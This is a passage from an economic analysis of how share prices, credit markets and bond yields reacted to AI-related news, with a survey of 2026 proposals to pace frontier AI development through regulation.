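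Limits on construction should hurt chipmakers and neoclouds and leave hyperscalers with more cash. Share prices fitted that prediction well on the first day of trading after the vote, but less well on the second. The table's closing prices for 4 November come from The Straits Times' *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data centre stocks tumble* (2026) and Kiplinger's *Dow Rallies 1,569 Points on Midterm Relief*. Those for 5 November come from Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) and International Business Times' *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout* (2026).

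| Share or index | 4 November | 5 November | Both days together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −3.1% | −12.25% | −15% |
| Nvidia | −3.2% | −9.3% | −12% |
| AMD | +1.0% | −17.3% | −16% |
| CoreWeave | −9.9% | −9.8% | −19% |
| Microsoft | +6.7% | −2% to −4% | +2% to +5% |
| Amazon | +6.1% | −2% to −4% | +2% to +4% |
| Alphabet | +3.2% | −2% to −4% | −1% to +1% |
| Meta | +1.4% | −2% to −4% | −3% to −1% |
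| Nasdaq Composite index | +1.4% | −5.5% | −4% |
| S&P 500 index | +1.6% | −4.4% | −3% |

On Wednesday, shares fell most in the companies most directly involved in building data centres. Vertiv, which makes cooling and power equipment for them, fell 13%, and Hut 8, which operates them, fell 23%. AMD rose only because it had just forecast faster growth. Scott Chronert of Citi Research said that a slower build-out would "change the fundamental trajectory" for many suppliers.

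Almost everything connected with AI fell on Thursday. The chip index had its worst day since March 2020. Nvidia lost $447 billion of market value and the memory-chip maker SanDisk fell 22%, according to 金融界's *民主党拿下参众两院多数引发AI数据中心监管担忧，纳指跌5.52%* (2026). Some widely quoted figures come from the middle of the day. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported the chip index down as much as 11.2% and CoreWeave down 12%, but the index fell further before the close and CoreWeave recovered slightly.

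Over the two days Microsoft and Amazon gained value while the S&P 500 lost 3%. Apple, which spends far less on data centres, rose by 5.3% on Wednesday, after oil prices dropped by about 8% because investors hoped the election would shorten the war with Iran. The drop lifted most of the market, so the cash Microsoft and Amazon would save by building less may not explain their gains. The gap between chipmakers and hyperscalers is therefore better evidence of how lower AI spending would affect share prices.

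With the β of 1.8 assumed for the September event study, Nvidia would normally have fallen by about 5% over the two days. It fell by 12%, so its abnormal return was about −7%, nearly three times that on the Monday after Amodei's first essay. By the same rough method, the chip index had an abnormal return of about −9%, compared with −5% in September.

### Why the election cannot explain all of it

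Investors knew the main election results before trading opened on Wednesday, and share prices usually respond to news within minutes, so something else must have contributed to a fall that came mostly on Thursday. Overnight, South Korea's main share index had lost more than 5%. The phone-chip maker Qualcomm and the chip designer Arm each fell about 11% after disappointing financial results. Oil prices rose again.

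AI shares had also been falling before the vote. On 2 November, the Nasdaq-100, an index of large and mostly technology companies, was more than 10% below its peak. Higher interest rates had made it harder for neoclouds to borrow, and a shortage of memory chips was holding back sales of other chips. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that once prices started to fall, automatic trading made the drop worse, as options traders hurried to cover their positions and hedge funds that follow fixed rules sold too.

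The general economic news was fairly good, though. Stanciuc notes that fewer Americans had claimed unemployment benefits, and that the yield on ten-year government debt fell from 4.90% to 4.84%. So fear of a recession or higher interest rates is a poor explanation for chipmakers losing an eighth of their value that day.

The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data-centre capacity due to open in the US in 2028. In August, UBS had thought construction was unlikely to stop. The estimate covers only new US capacity due in 2028, and projects at risk might be delayed rather than cancelled.

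If a chipmaker worth 20 times its annual profit sold only to American data centres and lost 30% of one year's profit, its value would fall by about 1.5%. Nvidia's abnormal loss was nearly five times as large, although Nvidia also sells to other countries. A loss of 7% would make sense if investors saw roughly a one-in-four chance that profits would stay 30% lower permanently. Either investors feared limits that would spread and last, or other news caused much of the selling.

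### What lenders made of CoreWeave

Lenders can insure a loan with a credit default swap, paying a yearly fee to a seller that covers the loss if the borrower fails to pay. The Korea Times reported that the fee for insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years reached a record on 5 November.

The election worsened a problem that debt had already created. The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default was already very high, having peaked in mid-October above $11.40 a year for every $100 of debt, according to Owen (2026), in *What CoreWeave's CDS spike means for AI debt*, which summarises a CNBC report. An analyst at S&P Global told CNBC that $10 or more is generally a sign of distress. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) also describes a surge in CoreWeave's borrowing costs that month.

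By 6 November, CoreWeave's 2032 bonds offered buyers a return of more than 16% a year if the company paid in full, as Owen notes in *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026). The bonds pay $9.625 a year on each $100 borrowed, so a 16% return implies a price of about $77. CoreWeave still owes the same interest on those bonds, but a similar new loan would cost it much more.

On 25 November the fee reached $15.34, according to the Chinese news agency Cailianshe. Assuming the seller would lose $60 of each $100 in a default, that fee would cover its expected losses at a default risk of about one in four each year, or more than 70% over five years. The true risk is probably lower, because sellers also charge for bearing uncertainty. Still, a neocloud that must keep borrowing to build is in a weak position to survive a long pause in construction, even if its existing data centres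 are full.

The Nasdaq opened higher on 6 November as chip shares began to recover, Kazin (2026) reports in *Nasdaq higher as chip stocks attempt to recover from brutal losses*, but the recovery did not last. The Nasdaq-100 fell by more than 4% on 25 November, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026), and on 4 December the Nasdaq Composite closed slightly below its 5 November level. Later bad news was about other things, so these falls need not mean that investors still feared limits on construction.

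### When a lab's sales disappoint

The bad news on 4 December was about demand. OpenAI's sales were well below its target. Nvidia fell 7.8%, the Nasdaq fell 2.4%, and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

Nvidia had problems of its own that day. The news site Semafor had reported that the company would probably miss the filing deadline for its quarterly accounts, and the day before, senators had questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the suspected diversion of its chips. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) lists Nvidia's delayed filing first among the causes of the market's fall. The shares had recently moved far more on news about Huang, rising by over 30% on 23 November, when Nvidia's board reinstated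 him as chief executive, according to Cailianshe.

Nvidia's share price is therefore a poor measure of how much OpenAI's weak sales worried investors. Shares in CoreWeave and in AMD and Broadcom, which also make AI chips, are a better measure because they fell sharply without any missed deadline. Nvidia's trouble might have made investors nervous about the whole industry, but it should have helped AMD if customers had wanted another supplier.

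Oracle's fall is the most consistent with OpenAI's troubles, because Oracle depends heavily on OpenAI's payments. Microsoft, another of OpenAI's suppliers, fell by more than 3%, although its shares rose in September when investors were thinking about slower building. A hyperscaler can gain by choosing to spend less, but not if its customer runs out of money after the hyperscaler has already built for it.

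Anthropic's shares rose that day, perhaps because some investors expected it to win the customers that OpenAI was failing to attract.

The day's economic news should have supported technology shares. The US had unexpectedly lost 6,000 jobs in November, so traders expected fewer interest-rate rises in 2027 and bond yields fell. Most shares outside technology held up. It was too early on 5 December to know whether the fall in technology shares would last.

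### A cheap model and a short panic

Nvidia's largest abnormal loss in any of these cases came on Monday 27 January 2025, after the Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests of reasoning. DeepSeek had estimated that training R1's base model cost under $6 million, which included the rental value of the chips for the final training run but not earlier experiments or salaries. Investors reasoned that if good models needed so few chips, the hyperscalers might be ordering too many.

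Nvidia fell by 17% and lost about $590 billion of market value, then the largest one-day loss by any company. The Nasdaq fell by 3% and the chip index by 9%. Oracle fell by 14% and the power company Vistra by 28%. Amazon barely moved, Meta rose by 2%, Microsoft fell by 2% and Alphabet by 4%. Nvidia's abnormal return, using a β of 1.8, was about −14%, twice as large as over the two days after the midterms.

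Much as in September 2026, companies that sold equipment lost heavily, while most of the companies that bought it lost little or gained. But cheaper AI differs from a slowdown because it might attract so many new users that total demand for chips rises, even if each task needs fewer of them, whereas a safety rule that delayed stronger models would not create those users.

The timing also shows that a one-day event study can be badly misleading. DeepSeek published its cost figure in December and released R1 a week before share prices fell. Prices moved only after its chatbot became the most popular free app in the American App Store and the story reached many more investors.

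Nvidia's shares rose 9% the next day. By mid-February they were within about 2% of their price before the fall, but President Trump's tariffs then brought the whole market down, and they did not pass that earlier price until June. The investors who sold on 27 January had expected demand to fall, but customers never cut their orders. Within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet announced capex of about $75 billion for 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both far more than in 2024. Nvidia's revenue grew by about 65% in its next financial year.

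### Companies that changed their own budgets

Meta offers a more direct test of what shareholders think of AI spending, because the company itself announced the change. In October 2022 it said it would raise capital spending from $32–33 billion in 2022 to $34–39 billion in 2023, largely to add computing power for AI. Its shares fell 25% the next day, reducing its market value by more than $80 billion.

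The planned increase in capex was about $4 billion, using the midpoint of each range. Even if Meta had spent that much extra every year forever and earned nothing from it, the present value of the cost would be about $40 billion at a 10% discount rate. So the capex plan can explain at most half of the loss. Meta's revenue had also fallen 4% from a year earlier and its profit had halved, its other costs were rising, and it was losing billions of dollars on virtual reality.

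In February 2023 Meta cut its capex plan by about $4 billion, to $30–33 billion, partly because it had designed cheaper data centres. Its shares rose by 23%. The capex plan was only part of the news, as Meta also lowered its forecast of other costs, beat expectations for revenue and promised to buy back another $40 billion of its shares. The gain lasted, and Meta's shares nearly tripled over 2023.

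In October 2025 Meta's shares fell by 11% after it said its capital spending would grow notably more in 2026 than in 2025. It had also taken a one-off tax charge of almost $16 billion, but this should matter little to a company worth nearly $2 trillion. Its revenue was growing by 26%, so falling sales cannot explain this drop, though they might explain the one in 2022.

Alphabet raised its own capex plan the same evening, from $85 billion to $91–93 billion, and its shares rose 2.5%. Alphabet could point to cloud customers who had already signed contracts for the new capacity. Meta has no large cloud business, so its shareholders had to trust that better AI would eventually increase its advertising sales. In January 2026 Meta announced a much larger capex plan, yet its shares rose 10% because it also forecast strong revenue growth. Shareholders seem to object to spending mainly when they cannot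 see what it will earn.

Gil Luria uses Amazon's retreat from warehouse building as an example of how hyperscalers might benefit from a slowdown. Amazon roughly doubled its delivery network during the pandemic, then found in 2022 that it had too much space and too many workers. When it admitted this and reported a quarterly loss that April, its shares fell 14% in a day. They lost half their value over 2022, a bad year for technology shares generally. Amazon delayed or cancelled dozens of warehouses and later laid off about 27,000 office staff.

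The benefit came in 2023, when Amazon's free cash flow rose to $36.8 billion from −$11.6 billion the year before and its shares gained 81%. Lower capex directly contributed only about $10 billion of the $48 billion improvement. The other $38 billion came from Amazon's operations, partly because sales grew by 12% and used warehouse space it had already paid for. Luria's comparison therefore applies to a hyperscaler with spare data centres and growing sales.

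Amazon's shareholders also had to wait. The first announcement that Amazon had built too much was bad news because it showed that the company had already wasted money. A safety rule that stopped new projects would not show that hyperscalers had wasted money on the data centres they already owned.

### Facebook pays for safety

Meta, then called Facebook, is the closest example of a company that accepted lower profits for the sake of safety. On 25 July 2018 it warned that revenue growth would slow in each of the next two quarters. It also expected its operating margin, the share of revenue left after the costs of doing business, to fall from 44% to around 35% over several years. One reason was the cost of making its platform safer, after scandals over Russian propaganda and the misuse of personal data. The shares fell by 19% the next day, which reduced the company's market value by about $119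 billion, then the largest one-day loss for any American company.

A fall in the margin from 44% to 35% cuts the profit on each dollar of revenue by a fifth, which could account for the whole drop even without slower growth. But Facebook was also spending heavily on data centres and new products, and it did not report safety costs separately. New European privacy rules had affected its business too, and it had lost daily users in Europe.

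On 1 November 2017, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that spending on security would reduce Facebook's profits, and that protecting its users mattered more than maximizing profit. The company forecast that its total costs would rise by 45–60% in 2018. Its shares fell by only 2% the next day. Revenue was then growing by 47% a year, and Facebook had not warned of a sharp slowdown. The comparison suggests that slower growth caused most of the fall in the share price in July 2018, though investors may not have taken the 2017 warning seriously.

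Facebook's shares did not return to their July 2018 price until January 2020. Shareholders could not outvote Zuckerberg, and the company kept hiring safety staff. Its large profits meant it did not need to raise money while its share price was low, whereas a lab with large computing bills might need to.

### Which news hurt which shares

The table lists the cases in order. People remember them because share prices moved so much, so they are better evidence of who gains and loses than of how large a typical reaction is.

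| Date | News | Who lost | Who gained or held up | Other causes | Did the move last? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2018 | Facebook forecasts slower growth and higher costs, including for safety | Facebook −19% | – | Privacy rules, data-centre costs | Yes, for about 18 months |
| April 2022 to 2023 | Amazon stops expanding its warehouses | Amazon −14% on the first day | Amazon +81% in 2023 | Quarterly loss in 2022; market recovery in 2023 | The loss reversed and the later gain lasted |
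| October 2022 | Meta raises its capex plan | Meta −25% | – | Falling revenue, virtual-reality losses | No, the shares recovered by January |
| February 2023 | Meta cuts its capex plan | – | Meta +23% | Better revenue, share buyback | Yes |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's cheap model | Nvidia −17%, chip index −9%, Oracle −14% | Meta +2%, Amazon flat | Few | No, mostly recovered within a month |
| October 2025 | Meta says capex will grow faster | Meta −11% | Alphabet +2.5% | Tax charge | Mostly recovered by January |
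| 4–5 November 2026 | Voters back limits on data centres | Chip index −15%, Nvidia −12%, CoreWeave −19% | Microsoft and Amazon | Weak results, costly borrowing, falls in Asia | Yes, as of 4 December, though other bad news followed |
| 4 December 2026 | OpenAI misses its target; Nvidia delays a filing | Nvidia −8%, Oracle, Microsoft −3% | Anthropic +4% | Nvidia's own troubles | Too early to know |

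Chipmakers' shares fell whenever investors expected the industry to buy fewer chips, whether because of politics, cheaper models or weak sales. Hyperscalers' shares did better when the news might let them spend less than when it raised doubts about who would pay for what they had built. Oracle's did badly in both cases because the company is more like a builder that depends on a few large customers. CoreWeave, which only went public in March 2025, fell heavily in both of the 2026 sell-offs.

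A rule that limited data-centre construction by every company would probably affect share prices much as the midterms did over the following two days, with heavy losses for chipmakers and neoclouds and much smaller losses, or gains, for Microsoft and Amazon. If orders kept growing anyway, chipmakers' shares might recover as they did after DeepSeek. If a listed lab slowed down alone and told investors to expect weaker growth, its shares would move more like Facebook's did in 2018. None of these cases matches a rule that slowed only the training of stronger models, because the labs could still use more chips every year to serve their customers.

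## What do systematic studies of shares and bonds show?

Price moves on a single day, such as 14 September 2026, are hard to interpret because other news always affects prices too. Researchers can reduce this problem by averaging over dozens of similar events, since unrelated news should push prices up about as often as down. AI slowdowns have been too rare to study this way, so economists have instead studied model releases, growth in the use of AI, and news about its risks.

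### Shares that rise when people use more AI

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures AI use with records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to more than 400 AI models. The records run from January 2024 to April 2026, and OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use. The paper's weekly index combines growth in the amount of text processed, the money spent and the number of users.

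They then estimated the AI exposure of every sizeable company listed in the US. A company has high exposure if its shares tend to do better than expected, given the market's return, in weeks when the index grows unusually fast. Each week they estimated exposure from the previous 13 weeks of returns, sorted the companies by it into five groups of about 680, and compared how the groups did over the following week.

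Over 108 weeks, the most exposed group beat the least exposed by an average of 0.60% a week, or about 37% a year compounded. Adjusting for company size, profitability, recent gains and other known influences only reduced the gap to 0.53% a week.

The gap was wider around releases of new models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Across 29 such releases, the most exposed shares beat the least exposed by 1.7% between the release and five trading days later, or by 0.9% after similar adjustments. The adjusted figure is only weakly significant. The gap began to open before the release and reached about 3.5% between five days before it and ten days after.

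The table shows how the average weekly gap varied.

| Comparison | Weekly gap between the most and least exposed shares |
| --- | --- |
| All weeks | 0.60% |
| Weeks without a release by one of the five labs | 0.34% |
| Exposure to the use of closed models only | 0.52% |
| Exposure to the use of open-weight models only | 0.23% (not statistically significant) |
| Developed markets abroad | 0.10% |
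| Emerging markets | 0.05% (not statistically significant) |

Few of the most exposed companies are widely thought of as AI companies, and the average exposure of high-technology companies is close to zero. Within the S&P 500, the advertising software company AppLovin has the highest exposure, and the travel company Expedia and the power company NRG Energy also rank high. The chipmaker AMD and the cosmetics maker Estée Lauder are among the 15 companies with the most negative exposure. Each estimate uses only 13 weekly returns at a time, so any one company's ranking is unreliable. But the study doesn't show that chipmakers gain when people use more AI, let alone that they would lose if progress slowed.

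The gap has two main explanations. Investors may demand a higher average return for holding exposed shares because those shares would do badly if AI disappointed. Or AI may have advanced faster than investors expected for two years, and these companies were lucky. In either case, bad news about AI should hurt the exposed shares. But if the gap was luck, it would also disappear once AI stopped beating expectations, even if no one slowed AI development.

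### Do investors demand a reward for bearing AI risk?

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, selected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that mentioned both AI and risk, used software to group them into recurring topics, and matched the topics to seven types of risk in a list compiled at MIT. Four types appeared often enough to measure daily: misinformation, privacy and security, malicious use, and social, economic and environmental harm.

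Shen then estimated how each share responded to unexpected changes in each measure. If investors dislike a risk and can't avoid it by spreading their money across many companies, shares that do badly when the risk gets worse should earn more on average to compensate them. Economists call this extra return a risk premium.

Of the four types of risk, only misinformation carried a reliable premium. After standard adjustments, shares that tended to rise with the misinformation measure earned 0.49–0.57% a month more (about 6–7% a year) than shares that tended to fall with it.

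The name of the winning category is misleading, because the measure peaked mostly when newspapers were covering AI policy, such as the passage of the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders, state laws and the labs' voluntary safety commitments. Shen therefore interprets a rise in the measure as a sign that AI policy is becoming clearer. Companies that invest heavily tend to be more exposed to it, which fits the idea that they benefit from knowing the rules.

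If Shen is right, a clear law might help heavy investors more than a long argument about what the law should be. But Shen came to this interpretation after seeing which measure carried a premium, and the premium also appears in data from before ChatGPT, when few people were discussing limits on frontier labs. The study puts the danger of people losing control of AI in a category for safety failures. It has no usable measure for that category, so it can't show whether investors demand a premium for bearing that danger.

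### Why explosive growth or extinction should raise interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that share prices are a poor guide to what investors expect from very powerful AI. A chance of extinction lowers the value of shares. Faster economic growth should raise profits, but it may also raise the discount rate. If a company's annual cash flow grows by 3% a year forever and investors discount it at 8%, the company is worth 20 times next year's cash flow. If growth rises to 4% and the discount rate to 9%, it is still worth 20 times. If the discount rate rises to 10% instead, it is worth only about 17 times, even though its cash flow is growing faster.

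Real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, should give a clearer signal. The argument has four steps:

1. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later.
2. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, because they won't be around to spend the money.
3. In both cases, fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates rise.
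4. If long-term real rates are low, investors as a group must not expect either outcome soon.

Economists express the first three steps in a formula known as the Ramsey rule, here with a term added for extinction:

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ (rho) measures impatience, or how much people prefer spending now to spending later.
- δ (delta) is the yearly chance of extinction.
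- γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer.
- g is the yearly growth in what people consume.

If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% a year and there is no risk of extinction, the real interest rate is 3%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, would raise the rate to 31%. With growth still at 2%, a 10% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 13%.

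Chow and colleagues offer some evidence that real interest rates are linked to growth. In the US, Britain, Australia and Canada, high real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap heavily, so they contain much less information than the number of data points suggests. The researchers found similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries.

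Long-term real rates were low when Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, so they concluded that either powerful AI was decades away or markets were badly wrong. In an interview recorded in March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range. He thought this rate ruled out confidence in 30% growth soon, but said 5% growth would be hard to detect.

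The test is weak for moderate probabilities too. Suppose investors see a 10% chance that within 30 years AI will either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that a bond payment no longer matters. They would pay 10% less for a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years, which would raise its yearly return by only about 0.4 percentage points. Even a 50% chance would add only about 2.4 points. Inflation policy and government borrowing can easily move interest rates by that much.

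### Bond yields fell when new models came out

If new models make investors expect faster growth or greater danger, bond yields should rise around their release. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) tested this with 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models. It tracked US government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 days after. Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds.

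The study repeated the calculation 5,000 times with random dates from the same years to see whether this could be chance. With windows of 15 trading days on either side of each date, random dates gave a result this extreme about 4% of the time, after allowing for the number of bonds tested. With 30-day windows, which pick up more unrelated news, the figure was 13%.

Andrews and Farboodi then used the forecasting website Metaculus to sort the releases. The typical forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. Yields fell clearly around the first group but did not clearly change around the second.

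*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) expanded the sample to 47 models, adding many open-weight ones, and found that yields moved in opposite directions depending on the type of release. The table compares the two studies.

| Releases | Number | Long-term government bond yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Andrews and Farboodi: forecasts of general AI moved closer | 17 | Fell |
| Andrews and Farboodi: forecasts moved further away | 13 | No clear change |
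| Björkegren: closed models | 24 | Fell by about 0.1 points |
| Björkegren: open-weight models | 23 | Rose by about 0.1 points |
| Björkegren: all models | 47 | Almost no change |

Björkegren found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI closer and those that pushed them back, so the two studies disagree about whether the speed of progress matters. The rise around open-weight releases is less certain than the fall around closed ones. Investors may respond differently to the two kinds of release because they care about who will profit from AI. Closed models may concentrate the gains in a few companies, while open-weight models spread them more widely and may lead more businesses to borrow and invest.

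### Why might good news about AI lower interest rates?

In the simplest economic model, Andrews and Farboodi's results mean that each release led investors to lower their forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points of growth or 2.9 points of risk. It is hard to believe that three years of rapid AI progress made investors that much more pessimistic about growth, or that much less worried about disaster. Andrews and Farboodi emphasised these two readings in a 2025 version of the paper, but by July 2026 they were giving more weight to alternatives.

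These alternatives are also the main objections to inferring AI forecasts from interest rates. One is that AI may enrich people who own shares while making other people's wages less valuable. Those who don't own shares might then save more and buy safe bonds, which would push interest rates down even as the economy grew. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year.

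The rich also tend to save a larger share of their income, so gains that go mostly to them could increase the supply of savings. Uncertainty can also increase saving, because people who don't know whether AI will make them rich or take their jobs have a reason to save in case it goes badly.

Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. If AI mainly brought new products, such as treatments that let people live much longer, people might save more now to afford them.

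Some economists think faster growth would make the US government more likely to repay its debts, so investors would accept a lower return on its bonds. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the cost of insuring against an American default barely changed around the releases.

These objections weaken the fourth step of the argument in particular. Low interest rates might mean that investors don't expect AI to change much, or that they expect it to change a lot but benefit only some people. Maresca's model produces lower rates at 11% growth, but the same forces would have to be much stronger to hold rates down at 30% growth.

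### Do the results work in reverse?

If reversed to predict the effects of a slowdown, these results give contradictory answers for interest rates. By Chow and colleagues' reasoning, a slowdown should lower real rates, since people would expect less growth, less danger or both. But if releases that speed up forecasts lower yields, as Andrews and Farboodi found, a slowdown should raise them. Either way, a change of 0.1 percentage points in the discount rate alters the value of a steadily growing company by only about 2%, so it would matter much less to a chipmaker than cancelled orders.

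In Andrews and Farboodi's data, yields didn't rise around the 13 releases that pushed forecasts back, which suggests that the effect may not be symmetric. But the study doesn't include any real setbacks for AI. Metaculus also asks whether AI with human-level intelligence will exist before 2040, and the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around those 13 releases, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17.

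Companies' borrowing costs may behave differently. The extra yield that investors demand for lending to financially sound companies rather than the government rose around the 13 slower releases and didn't fall significantly around the faster ones. That would be worrying for AI companies that rely on debt, but it is one of many results the researchers checked, and none of the 13 releases was a deliberate slowdown.

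The results for shares are even less informative. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved much around either group, but their method could easily miss a moderate effect. If Nvidia's shares move by about 3% on an ordinary day, chance alone would typically shift the average price change over 30 windows of 60 trading days by about 4%. The method would therefore not detect an effect as large as Nvidia's abnormal return of −2.5% after Amodei's first essay.

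There are also economic reasons to doubt that a slowdown would simply reverse the effects of AI advances. A retailer that has used AI to cut its costs keeps those savings if progress slows, so it should lose less from a slowdown than it gained from the advances. A chipmaker is more exposed because it depends on new orders every year. Reversing the results could therefore overstate the harm to companies that use AI and understate the harm to their suppliers.

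How much a share price moves also depends on how surprising the news is. Suppose a law would reduce a chipmaker's value by 10%, and investors already think it is 80% likely to pass. The shares will have fallen 8% before the vote. They will fall about another 2% if the law passes and rise nearly 9% if it fails. The move on the day of the vote is therefore about four times as large if the law fails, even though the law's full effect is 10% in both cases. Model releases are frequent and partly expected, with 16 of Andrews and Farboodi's 30 dates in 2025 alone, whereas a binding rule on all labs would be rare.

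The danger of a catastrophe complicates the comparison further, because a deliberate slowdown, unlike a disappointing model, can give researchers time to reduce that danger. Suppose a new model adds 3% to the value of a lab's shares through higher expected sales but takes away 1% by making a disaster more likely, so the shares rise by 2%. If a safety delay lowered the share value by the same 3% through lost sales but raised it by 3% by making a disaster less likely, the shares would not move. Reversing the effect of the release would have predicted a 2% fall.

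If closed labs held back while open-weight developers carried on, investors would also have to reassess both groups. Björkegren's results suggest that bond markets treat the two differently.

### The pause letter and the vetoed law

A more direct approach is to study days when a slowdown became more or less likely. There are two obvious candidates from before 2026. On 22 March 2023, an open letter asked all labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 29 September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models.

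Andrews and Farboodi's study covers the dates of the letter and the veto but doesn't treat either as an event. The letter appeared six trading days after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the veto came less than three weeks after it released o1-preview, so the estimated effects of those two releases include any effect the letter and the veto had on bond yields. The GPT-4 window also includes the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, which happened two trading days before the release and shook the whole bond market. Leaving out any single release date gave similar results, so neither the letter nor the veto can explain the general fall in yields, but either could still have moved prices at the time.

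## Can governments change the incentives, and what holds them back?

A law that slowed every lab at once would remove the disadvantage of slowing alone, which is why labs in Gan's model accept much longer delays under a common rule. So a company can sincerely ask for a limit that it won't adopt on its own.

In 1969, American cigarette makers made a similar request, offering to stop advertising on television together if Congress exempted them from competition law. Much of this advertising only moved smokers from one brand to another, but a company that stopped alone would have lost sales. Congress instead banned the advertisements from January 1971. The ban helped the industry in one way, because broadcasters no longer had to balance cigarette advertisements with free anti-smoking messages.

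### From a staff letter to a draft law

The table lists the main proposals and agreements of 2026.

| Date | Proposal or agreement | Main content | Whom it binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 28 July | Letter from AI company staff | The US should help develop ways to slow AI if necessary | Nobody |
| 12 September | Amodei's three steps | Outside evaluators in every lab, limits shared by labs in democracies, then talks with authoritarian governments | Anthropic, by its own promise to admit evaluators |
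| 29 September | White House Accord | Safety controls and audits at six companies | Nobody in law |
| 30 November | Amodei's outline of a law | Five requirements, including a speed limit | Anthropic, by its own promise of a weaker speed limit |
| 30 November | OpenAI's memo | Shared limits on how far AI may surpass people | Nobody |

The letter's 1,134 signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). They asked for international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but weren't asking anyone to slow down yet.

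In September Amodei went further and said the labs must slow down. His first step, which Anthropic took alone, was to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. His second was for labs in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed. He warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government help. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

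By November, Amodei wanted a law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five elements for it: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace the most advanced models. He still considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The most specific part of the proposal is the speed limit, which would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to develop the next one. As VandeHei and Allen describe it, the wait covers only this use, so a lab could presumably sell the model in the meantime. It could also keep doing research with its older models. The rule would cost labs much less revenue than delaying a release for the same period, and chipmakers might lose no orders. But Amodei also suggested letting the government block a model's training or release, which could cost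 a lab far more.

*Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait. The legal version would be four to six times as long. One would expect this difference from a company that can manage a short delay alone but wants its rivals to share a longer one.

In OpenAI's memo, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman instead want labs to prove that their safeguards work before AI crosses each new threshold of ability relative to people. This requirement could stop a lab for years if it couldn't prove its model safe. Investors would therefore find the cost much harder to predict than that of a fixed wait, which delays every lab by the same time however dangerous its model is.

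Researchers outside the labs have suggested stricter rules. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, set out tentative ideas for American regulation. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, lists four options from their group, the AI Futures Project:

- Labs temporarily stop improving their most advanced models and use all their computing power to serve customers.
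- Labs use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for published safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models stronger.
- Labs do AI research only with models that are at least nine months old.
- Outside assessors estimate the danger, and no company may cause more than a 1% risk of human extinction or a similar disaster in a month.

Amodei's wait resembles the nine-month rule but is only a third as long or less.

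A few laws already bind the labs. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and the European Union's AI Act requires them to assess and reduce serious risks. Neither limits how fast a lab may develop stronger models.

### Why audits alone may not slow anyone down

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord. Each promised four layers of protection, which Gan lists as internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

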